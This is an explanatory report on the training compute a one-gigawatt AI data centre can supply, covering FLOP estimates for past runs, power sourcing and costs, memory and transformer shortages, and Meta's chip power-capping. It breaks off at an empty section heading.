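# Turning gigawatts into AI capability: how much training a large computing cluster can deliver, and what limits it

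## The question, the units and the chain from power to model

Developers make a large AI model in a training run, a long computation in which specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. The main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Companies now describe their computing sites by how much electrical power the sites draw. The usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

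Sites of this size already exist. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI models and hardware, is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1.1 GW of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. Meta has finished the first phase of Prometheus, an Ohio cluster it announced at 1 GW, and has trained its Muse Wonder model there, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026).

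Suppose a company uses the whole of such a site for one training run lasting several months. How much better a model does it get, and which limit does it reach first? The limit could be the number of chips the power supply can feed, the time those chips spend waiting for one another, breakdowns, the time available for the run, or a shortage of text and tasks worth training on. The gigawatt figure in an announcement can be used to estimate only the number of chips.

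### What a training run does

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are somewhat shorter on average than an English word. The first stage of training, pretraining, repeats a short cycle. The chips take a batch of tokens, often several million. In the forward pass, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position in the text, and the software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows to calculate an error. The backward pass then works back through the formula to find how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. Finally, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the next batch begins. A run on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 15 million, repeats this cycle a million times.

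The cost of the cycle is easy to count. A FLOP is one floating-point calculation, such as a single addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that, because it has to compute the effect of a change both in the parameters and in the signals that pass between the model's layers. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for predicting the results of larger runs, adds these up to the factor of 6 that nearly everyone in the field uses:

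training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for instance, has 8 billion parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists its training data as 36 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, we count only the active parameters, those used to process any one token, as *UberWeb* does. An MoE model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary ("dense") model with 50 billion, though the chips still have to store the full trillion. The formula is approximate for both kinds of model and leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes significant when the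 texts are very long.

Post-training follows pretraining, and reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of it that now uses a lot of compute (computing work and the hardware that does it). In RL, the model generates multiple complete attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a mathematics problem. A program or another model scores them. The software then changes the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the updated model tries the next set of tasks.

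There is less agreement on how to count the FLOP of RL. *Neural Thickets* (2026), which compares several ways of improving a pretrained model, counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token for GRPO, a common RL method: 2 for a forward pass, 2 for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and 4 for the backward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10: 2 for generating the rollouts, 2 for the reference copy, and the full 6 for the update. The same RL run can look a quarter larger under the second count. *Neural Thickets* counts 14 for PPO, a method that also trains a second model to predict the scores.

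As an invented but plausible example, suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and each RL step uses 1,000 questions, with 16 attempts per question and 10,000 tokens per attempt. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, one step takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a thousand steps take 1.3 × 10²³. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seventy times as much as the thousand steps. That proportion was normal until recently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at about 100 to 1 before new methods in late 2024 made it worthwhile to use far more compute for RL.

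### From watts to FLOP

Watts and FLOP/s are both rates. Watts measure the energy a device uses per second, and FLOP/s measures the number of calculations a chip does per second. A training run needs a total amount of energy and calculation, which is the average rate multiplied by the length of the run. Gigawatts multiplied by hours give energy in gigawatt-hours, and FLOP/s multiplied by seconds gives FLOP.

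Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, shows the difference. It starts from 246 million chip-hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip with a maximum draw of 700 watts. It multiplies by 2.03 to include the other hardware around the chips, such as network switches, which gives the IT power. Another factor of 1.2 covers cooling and electrical losses and gives the site power. The last factor is about three quarters, because chips in training draw that share of their maximum on average, and it brings the total to 310 gigawatt-hours. A site drawing a steady gigawatt would use that much in thirteen days.

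For a site of one gigawatt, the route from power to completed calculation is a single product:

**chips per gigawatt × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × goodput × seconds = training FLOP**

The number of chips per gigawatt depends on how much power each chip draws and on the overheads just described. Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that is never idle. It depends heavily on the number format, because a chip does more calculations per second when each number has fewer digits, so a peak figure is hard to interpret without its format. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for the model's arithmetic while training is progressing. Goodput is the share of the run's time that yields lasting progress, excluding time lost to failures, restarts and repeated work. The seconds are calendar time, so a 100-day run has 8.64 million.

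The factors multiply, so reducing any one of them by a tenth reduces the total by a tenth, whether the loss comes from missing chips or missing days. Losses also compound, so utilisation of 40% and goodput of 90% leave 36% of the chips' theoretical output.

The same product explains the growth in compute of past training runs. Epoch AI finds that the power used by the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year, the energy efficiency of leading chips 40% a year, and the length of runs 26% to 50% a year. If run length also grew 40% a year, total growth would be 2.2 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 4.3-fold a year, which matches the four- to fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, increased power accounts for a little over half of that growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs.

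One can also use the product to check a published figure. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours could have supplied at most 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that format. Epoch estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies that utilisation and goodput together reached 56%. That is high; planners more commonly assume 40%. xAI may have done part of the work in a lower-precision format, or one of the two estimates may be off. Epoch warns that both rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague".

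### How large the runs have been

| Training run | FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from hardware and duration; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI; low precision |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, from hardware, duration and xAI's statements |
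| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI; the largest run it knows of |
| A 1 GW site for 100 days | a few times 10²⁷ | arithmetic, order of magnitude only |

The last row uses New Carlisle as a stand-in. Epoch AI rates its computing power as equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. If 40% of peak throughput goes to useful arithmetic, that delivers 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about five times the training compute of Grok 4 and over a hundred times that of GPT-4. Each whole-numbered GPT model used to take a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if it had followed this pattern. A cluster the size of New Carlisle could supply that in about six weeks.

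All the table's figures for finished runs except Llama 3.1's are outsiders' estimates, because the leading developers no longer disclose the numbers. Meta published the parameter count and the number of training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, and the total compute follows from the formula above. Where a company gives a model's size and training tokens, or its chips and training time, Epoch AI calculates the compute from them. Where it gives neither, Epoch may infer the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now include most of the leading models.

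Even Epoch's own numbers for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. In its 2025 article, Epoch assumes, for illustration, that pretraining cost about $200 million. At the price per FLOP implied by Epoch's figures for Grok 4 ($490 million for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), $200 million would pay for about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the entry in the table.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how little information outsiders now have about a model's training. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the common kind of AI chip) but declined to discuss its internals. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave a figure of about 100,000, which PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang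 says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) took to mean server racks. The figure must refer to chips, because each rack holds 72 and 100,000 racks would hold over seven million.

Training compute depends on the type of chip, how much of its peak speed is used and how long training lasts, as well as on the number of chips. If the chips are GB200s, with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and training uses 40% of that peak, then 30 days gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 days gives 8.6 × 10²⁶. The shorter run would use about half as much compute as Grok 4's training, and the longer one well over Grok 4's total. OpenAI has not said how long Astra trained.

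These totals also cover only the final run. Developers use far more compute on experiments beforehand. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's research and development compute at roughly $9 billion in 2025, compared with a few hundred million dollars for a very large single run. There is also no agreement on whether the total for a small model that learns from text generated by a larger one should include the compute used to train the larger model.

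### From FLOP to a better model

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time gives the amount of calculation a site can complete. The quality of the resulting model also depends on three other things.

The developer has to choose a size for the model. By the formula above, 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP will train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 400 trillion tokens, one with 4 trillion on 100 trillion tokens, or anything in between. The developer also has to find or generate enough data. Four hundred trillion tokens is eleven times the 36 trillion listed for Qwen3, and RL needs a comparable supply of tasks that a program can score. A planner also needs to predict what the run will achieve. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to smaller runs, helps by predicting a model's error in predicting text from its parameters, data and training compute. That error doesn't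 directly measure whether the model can do the tasks customers care about, such as repairing a program.

GPT-5 is the standard example of why models should not be ranked by FLOP. Epoch AI believes OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch's explanation is that new RL methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, a figure it calls a rough estimate from limited data.

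Epoch and others who expect larger training runs to remain worthwhile regard GPT-5 as a temporary pause in the growth of training compute while OpenAI learned to scale RL. Skeptics who think giant clusters are no longer useful for training point to GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model. Transformer reports that the model's disappointing reception reinforced scepticism about scaling within AI companies.

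An imaginary site makes the dispute easier to reason about. It draws 1 GW, including cooling and electrical losses, and is filled with Nvidia GB200 chips in NVL72 systems, each of which joins 72 chips by links much faster than the ordinary cluster network. Every chip works on the same training run. The nearest real counterpart is Meta's Prometheus cluster. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes GB200 NVL72 as the first of its hardware platforms, though Meta is adding two newer generations of Nvidia chips and spreads the cluster over several buildings. The imaginary site has one kind of chip and one owner with a single purpose, so it is simpler than anything a company would build, which probably makes the result a little too favorable.

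## Getting power, chips and money to one site

The imaginary site needs a gigawatt of electricity, the chips to use it and roughly $30 billion, all at about the same time. Chips lose value in storage if they arrive before the power does, and a power plant earns nothing until the chips are ready. The large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach their first gigawatt.

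### Routes to a gigawatt

Developers usually ask the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load, then orders and builds whatever is missing. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-centre projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the wait in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

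Developers in a hurry therefore build their own power plants. The efficient choice would be a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, but buyers of these turbines also wait up to seven years, so developers buy smaller machines. For OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe bought 29 aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. Another OpenAI partner ordered more than 670 piston engines to supply 2.58 GW. xAI used gas turbines and Tesla's Megapack batteries at Colossus 2, its site in Memphis. Batteries cover gaps in the supply and make it possible to run a site on solar panels.

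*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long solar panels with batteries would take to build at a site with no grid connection, and what they would cost. Most of the figures below come from that paper. The construction costs and the Abilene timing come from Cleanview, and the grid price is Epoch AI's average, weighted by where developers are building.

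| Route | Time until the site has power | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | about 8 cents per kWh; $9–11 billion per GW to build, without chips |
| Large gas plant on site | about 4 years, including the wait for turbines | near grid prices at large scale |
| Small gas turbines on site | 12 months for the first two buildings at Abilene | $19.2 billion per GW to build, without chips |
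| Off-grid solar and batteries | 2 years | 27 cents per kWh in West Texas, more in cloudy places |

Developers of the largest planned data center campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), which draws on more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW.

The record so far is less encouraging. Crusoe finished its first two Abilene buildings faster than any others Cleanview has measured, but power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. The next two buildings, due in March 2026, were still not running in June. Amazon started building New Carlisle for Anthropic at around the same time as Crusoe started Abilene, connected it to the grid, and passed a gigawatt in March 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Amazon had a grid connection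 to use and a developer at the back of a seven-year queue does not. But building a private power plant can also cause delays. New Mexico's land office, for example, blocked the gas pipeline for another Stargate site.

### Why off-grid power can be worth its price

Newkirk and colleagues compare solar and batteries with gas at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. They model a load of 100,000 H100 chips training almost continuously, plus cooling, which they calculate hour by hour from local weather. With a margin for the hottest hours, the facility needs 131 MW. For each location, they search for the cheapest solar-and-battery design and the cheapest gas plant that would carry the full load in at least 99% of hours, allowing for ageing panels and batteries. They then divide each option's discounted lifetime cost by the discounted energy it delivers to get a cost per kilowatt-hour.

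The grid is generally better on that measure. A solar site has to keep running through the longest cloudy spell of the year, so it needs far more panels and batteries than its average consumption would suggest. A dry site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, yet power costs 21 cents per kWh at the first and 61 at the second. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so a site wired for it throughout saves 18% on average by leaving out the inverters that convert to alternating current.

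The ranking changes when Newkirk and colleagues count the computing a company loses while it waits. They add $2.40, the market rent of an H100, to the cost of every route for each chip-hour lost before the site opens. Direct-current solar is then cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid at the other 15%. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, solar is still cheapest at about 55% of locations, with gas at 35% and the grid at 9%.

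The hundred thousand chips in the study's facility, at $2.40 an hour each, provide computing time worth $2.1 billion a year. At an average draw of about 100 MW, their electricity would cost roughly $240 million a year from the West Texas solar plant and $73 million at Epoch's grid price. The grid would save about $165 million a year, so a company that waits one extra year for it would need about thirteen years of cheaper electricity to make up for the lost computing time.

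The same reasoning limits how reliable the supply should be. Raising availability from 90% to 99% of hours is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing, which covers the cost of the extra equipment in nearly every climate. Raising it further to 99.9% isn't worth the cost anywhere.

Some of the assumptions favour solar. Newkirk and colleagues assume that land is available without delay, but solar plants at the scale they model cover hundreds to thousands of acres, and a gigawatt would need about eight times as much land as their 131 MW. Some of the protective equipment for large direct-current systems is not yet on the market. They assume gas plants take at least three years, while developers have been starting up much sooner with small turbines. They do mention rented turbines, but expect the supply to run out. Other choices favour the grid, such as leaving out the cost of the new lines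 and substations that a large customer may require. Their estimates of grid waits come from the queue of power plants seeking to connect, and customers seeking power may wait for a different length of time.

### What a month of delay costs

A cruder calculation for the imaginary site avoids most of these assumptions. It starts from the capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The total is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. Other estimates are higher. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein analysts estimate $35 billion for GB200 systems. Nvidia's figure is $50–60 billion, but they think it refers to later chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Foxconn's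 chairman of up to $47 billion for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI spreads the cost over the life of the equipment by counting 24% of the price of servers and networks and 13% of the price of the facility each year, enough to repay both with interest. For $30 billion, split between hardware and everything else in Epoch's proportions, that comes to $6.2 billion a year, or about $510 million a month. A gigawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which costs $730 million at 8.34 cents per kWh. Sites draw less than their maximum on average, and at Epoch's figure of 71% the bill is about $520 million. **One month of idle capital therefore costs about as much as a year of electricity.** On Foxconn's figures, a month of depreciation costs about half as much as a year of power.

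Crusoe's site at Abilene, which has its own gas plant, costs $19.2 billion per gigawatt, about $9 billion more than an ordinary site. That difference equals the cost of leaving the capital idle for about eighteen months. Ignoring fuel and grid bills, the gas plant therefore has to let the site open about eighteen months earlier to pay for itself. So far Abilene has no such lead over New Carlisle.

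The calculation also shows that much of the case for off-grid solar depends on compute being scarce enough to rent for well above its capital cost. Off-grid solar avoids a one-time delay, but the owner pays for its more expensive electricity every year. Newkirk and colleagues find that at the median location solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. Spread over the 100,000 chips in the study, a capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt is roughly 90 cents per chip-hour. A company that valued its chips at what they cost would therefore do better to wait for the grid in most places. It would lose even less by waiting if it could postpone delivery of the chips.

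### Memory, packaging, turbines and transformers

An AI chip combines a processor, or logic die, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. A step called advanced packaging joins them on one base. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental burden of AI video, cites evidence that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Manufacturers can still divert logic capacity from phones and PCs to AI, but little packaging or HBM capacity remains to divert. Growth in those two has to come from new factories, which take years to build.

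Memory looks like the tighter of the two now. By May 2026 it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns the memory maker SK Hynix, expects the shortage to last until 2030 and capacity to double in five years. His group sells memory, so he has an interest in seeming indispensable. Doubling in five years is growth of only 15% a year, but HBM output could grow faster if manufacturers convert lines that now make ordinary memory.

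These shortages limit how many gigawatt sites the world can fill more than they limit one rich company's ability to fill a single site. Epoch AI estimates that customers had received the equivalent of 15 million H100s by late 2025, so New Carlisle's roughly 700,000 would be less than 5% of that total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company may own 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. A company of that size can outbid smaller buyers.

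Outbidding rivals helps less with power equipment. Cleanview reports that the three main makers of combined-cycle turbines, which were hurt by a gas bubble in the early 2000s, have raised prices and don't plan to expand production much. A developer can avoid the wait for these turbines by using jet engines, piston engines or fuel cells, although the wait for jet engines has also lengthened. Transformers are harder to avoid because nearly every route needs them, and Newkirk and colleagues describe multi-year backlogs for transformers, the special steel used in them, and high-voltage circuit breakers. Memory is probably the scarcest input for the industry as a whole in 2026, but for a single site with a rich owner, the scarcest input is more likely to be power equipment.

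### Reading a capacity claim

A gigawatt in a press release can refer to contracted capacity (a supplier has signed a contract), built capacity (the buildings stand), powered capacity (the site can draw the power) or populated capacity (working chips are in place to use it). Years can separate the first from the last. Epoch AI assumes that getting from a finished roof to a working data hall alone takes 150 days, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, so outsiders can estimate built and powered capacity reasonably well, but they usually have to infer how many chips are inside.

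OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had reached its goal of 10 GW of American computing capacity, originally set for 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. That much capacity can't be built in 90 days, so the total must include capacity that had not yet been built. Epoch AI had calculated from OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity that the company's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, that is less than 3 GW. Plans can also fall through, as an expansion at Abilene did, and OpenAI has paused a British project over energy costs and dropped a Norwegian one.

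The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had crossed 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch's September estimate was about 946 MW of IT power, and the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. Adding Epoch's usual 40% for cooling and losses at such a site brings site power to about 1.3 GW. The gigawatt claim is therefore reasonable for site power by the autumn. It is slightly high for IT power, but the gap is well within the method's error, since Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The April target has less support, because Epoch now projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 GW of IT power in 2027.

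Even the chips already installed at a site don't necessarily all serve one training run or one company. According to Epoch AI's records, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the older Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it.

### How large the largest run could get

Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 GW. Epoch AI assumes that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, that chips keep getting more efficient, and that runs lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because developers don't want to wait much longer for results. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency improves 1.4-fold and runs lengthen by 15%, the power needed grows about 2.8-fold a year, which is within the forecast's range of 2.2 to 2.9. Epoch AI doesn't model in detail whether anyone can supply that much power,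 and warns that the upper end may not be feasible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the 4 to 16 GW range, so it adds little independent evidence on demand. On supply, it judges that the US is probably building enough power plants and transmission for training runs of about 10 GW, and that chip production can keep pace until 2030 "if investment is sustained". It treats continued investment as an unknown.

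Sites now under construction suggest something smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The current record is about 1,037 MW, at New Carlisle, and would reach about 3.6 GW by mid-2028 if the trend continued. But the largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned capacity, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 GW by then. Companies need much of their new capacity to serve users, which doesn't require one enormous site, so they have less reason to build single training systems as large as the trend implies. Someone could still build a larger site in time, because Epoch lists only sites where construction has begun and the fastest builders have needed about a year. Developers could also link several sites for one training run.

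All these forecasts depend on money. At $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, a 4 GW system costs $120 billion and a 16 GW system costs $480 billion. A training run costs much less than the site because it uses the equipment for only part of its life. A hundred days on the imaginary site incur about $1.7 billion in capital charges. But someone still has to finance the whole site and find paying uses for it after the run.

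There are signs of financial strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which growth in spending would depend increasingly on savings and outside finance. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, calls capital rather than compute the main bottleneck. Epoch AI disagrees, at least for the leading developers. It cites Anthropic, to which institutional investors lend money upfront in return for a promise of long-term payments. Broadcom and Google, which gain from the deployment, make those payments more dependable. This is good evidence that large loans are available now, but weaker evidence that they will be in 2029, because the suppliers backing the loans depend on the same AI demand as the borrower.

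The low end of the forecast range, 4 GW by 2030, is plausible. Fairwater's 2.3 GW of IT power is about 2.7 GW with cooling and losses, so 4 GW would take a site 1.5 times the size. Reaching 16 GW would take a site six times the size and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would have to commit most of the money before knowing how well models trained at 2 or 3 GW had sold.

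## Fitting the most computing into a fixed power supply

The number of chips a company can run on a fixed power supply depends on how much power each chip is allowed to draw. At a 150 MW site that is part of its 1 GW cluster, Meta installed 83,000 GB200s, more than the supply could run at full power, and held each one below its maximum. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned the site and what its engineers measured afterwards.

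### Choosing a power limit

A GB200's owner can set its power limit at 1,200 W or lower. Call the limit p, the number of chips that fit N(p), and the training speed of each chip f(p). Meta wanted the limit that gives the largest total:

**total computing = N(p) × f(p)**

Each chip also needs a share of the other equipment in its rack and of the network, and those shares stay the same when p falls. The power that one chip takes from the site's budget is therefore

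g(p) = 0.9 × (p + other rack equipment per chip + network per chip)

and N(p) is the whole budget divided by g(p). The factor of 0.9 is there because the parts almost never reach their peaks at the same moment. (The paper's printed formula divides by 0.9, but its rack budget multiplies, as the reasoning requires. The best p is the same either way.) Maximising N × f then means maximising f(p)/g(p), the computing per watt. Lowering the limit pays as long as speed falls by a smaller percentage than g does.

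Meta had to choose each chip's power limit 6 to 12 months before the chips went on general sale, so it took its values of f(p) from simulated pretraining runs. At 1,000 W instead of 1,200 W, each chip is 5% slower but the whole cluster is 9% faster. Those figures imply that the site holds about 15% more chips and that each chip, with its share of other equipment, needs about 13% less power. At 900 W, each chip is 12% slower than at 1,200 W and the cluster is 6% faster.

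Chips lose so little speed because much of a training step doesn't depend on the chip's arithmetic speed. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's H200 meets a lower power limit by slowing the clock of its arithmetic units, while the memory clock hardly changes. Work limited by memory or the network therefore continues at nearly the same pace. Arithmetic slows by less than the power falls, because a slower clock also lets the chip run at a lower voltage. A low enough power limit also slows memory. On the GB200, memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W, but it drops 15% when the limit falls to 800 W.

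Colangelo and colleagues also provide an independent check on Meta's simulations. They ran 131 training jobs on up to 32 H200s under power limits from 200 to 700 W, and divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost. The ratio was above 1 in every group of jobs, with a median of 1.43 for pretraining mixture-of-experts models and 1.27 for dense models. For a whole site, the break-even ratio is about 1.3 on Meta's figures, because each extra chip needs its own rack equipment and networking, which also use power. The median for mixture-of-experts pretraining, the work Meta planned for, is above that level, and the median for dense models is slightly below it. The medians probably understate the benefit of a mild power cut because they include jobs run at very low limits, and Colangelo and colleagues warn against comparing the ratio between chip generations. Still, Meta's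 9% may not apply to a site that trains dense models.

Meta settled on 960 W, 80% of the maximum. It calculated that the power budget would then fit 86,000 chips instead of 74,000 and deliver around 11% more computing. (It installed 83,000 because of other limits, such as the number of ports on the network switches.) If computing hardware makes up $30 billion of every $44 billion spent on a site, as Epoch AI estimates, buying 16% more chips raises the cost of the whole site by about 11%. The extra computing therefore costs roughly as much per unit as the rest, and the owner doesn't have to wait for another power connection.

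After installation, Meta found that it had been too cautious. Engineers checked the power supplies' readings against an oscilloscope and sensors further up the electrical system, and the readings overstated the racks' consumption. With corrected readings, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 W, which made the expected workloads 2% to 3% faster. Software called Dimmer added about 2% more. It monitors the electrical equipment and lowers the limits only when a panel or switchboard nears its rating, so the chips can run faster the rest of the time. It slows all the racks under that device together, because a training job runs at the speed of its slowest chip.

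### Where the rest of the power goes

Meta's 150 MW is IT power, based on its traditional allowance of 2.5 MW of computing equipment for each of the site's 60 main switchboards. For the GB200s, Meta planned up to 2.7 MW of computing equipment per switchboard, plus 0.3 MW for cooling the building, so the 60 switchboards can deliver 180 MW in total. The table divides the paper's figures by the number of chips.

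| Use | Power per chip |
|---|---|
| GB200 rack, including the chip | 1,370 W |
| Liquid-cooling units beside the racks | 40 W |
| Network between the racks | 150 W |
| Storage and supporting servers | 140 W |
| Reserve for bringing the site into service | 120 W |
| *IT power* | *1,820 W* |
| Cooling for the building | 220 W |
| Stranded by uneven layout | 100–120 W |
| *Site power* | *about 2,150 W* |

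Dividing 150 MW and 180 MW by 83,000 chips gives 1.81 kW and 2.17 kW per chip, which agree well with the subtotals. The chip's 960 W limit is less than half of the power the site has to supply for it.

Stranded power is capacity that a site has but can't safely use. Racks of chips, switches and storage draw different amounts of power, and they don't divide evenly among the switchboards. At Meta's site, the average switchboard had 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. The switchboards with the least spare power limit any job that spans the site. Ardestani and colleagues put the loss at 5% to 10% of the site's power. Moving a few storage racks helps a little, but moving the GPU racks would mean re-laying large amounts of optical fibre.

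Nvidia's breakdown for a representative 100 MW site is more pessimistic. It allots 20 MW to the facility, 10 MW to losses in the racks and 10 MW to "operational inefficiency", which leaves 60 MW for AI work. The third item covers failures, restarts and saving progress, which goodput already includes, so multiplying the 60 MW by goodput counts them twice.

### Chips per gigawatt

A gigawatt of IT power runs about 550,000 GB200s at 1.81 kW each. The imaginary site's gigawatt is site power, so it runs about 460,000 at 2.17 kW each. The site would need nearly 1.2 GW of site power to run 550,000.

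To convert a number of chips into FLOP/s, we need the peak speed of one chip. Nvidia's data sheet for the GB200 NVL72 lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for the 72 chips, or 5 × 10¹⁵ each. That is the sparse peak, which a chip reaches only if half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros in a fixed pattern that it can skip. Ordinary training doesn't have such zeros, so we use the dense peak, which is half as high at 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the same figure. The imaginary site therefore has a 16-bit peak of about 1.15 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a site with a gigawatt of IT power has about 1.4 × 10²¹, though a real run uses only part of the peak.

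A planner should treat 460,000 chips per gigawatt as a good result. Epoch AI estimates site power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment, and by about 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at the peak. A chip running at 1,200 W would therefore need 2.9 kW of site power, which allows 340,000 chips per gigawatt. Meta fits more partly because it lowered the power limit and set aside just 11% for cooling, though cooling exceeded that share for short periods in summer. Nvidia puts the cooling and electrical overhead of Blackwell systems, the family that includes the GB200, at 25%.

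### How much a new generation of chips adds

Ardestani and colleagues also compare the GB200 with the H100 at the same 150 MW. The site would hold about 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s at 960 W. Each GB200 trains 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so the site would train 1.9 times as fast with GB200s, even though it would hold fewer of them.

The comparison slightly favors the GB200 for two reasons. It allows the GB200, but not the H100, 8% more IT power than the nominal 150 MW. Also, simple division using the paper's power figure for H100 racks gives about 116,000 H100s, which would lower the ratio to 1.8. The improvement is still large and fits the longer trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a 1.9-fold gain takes a little over two years.

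### Arithmetic with fewer digits

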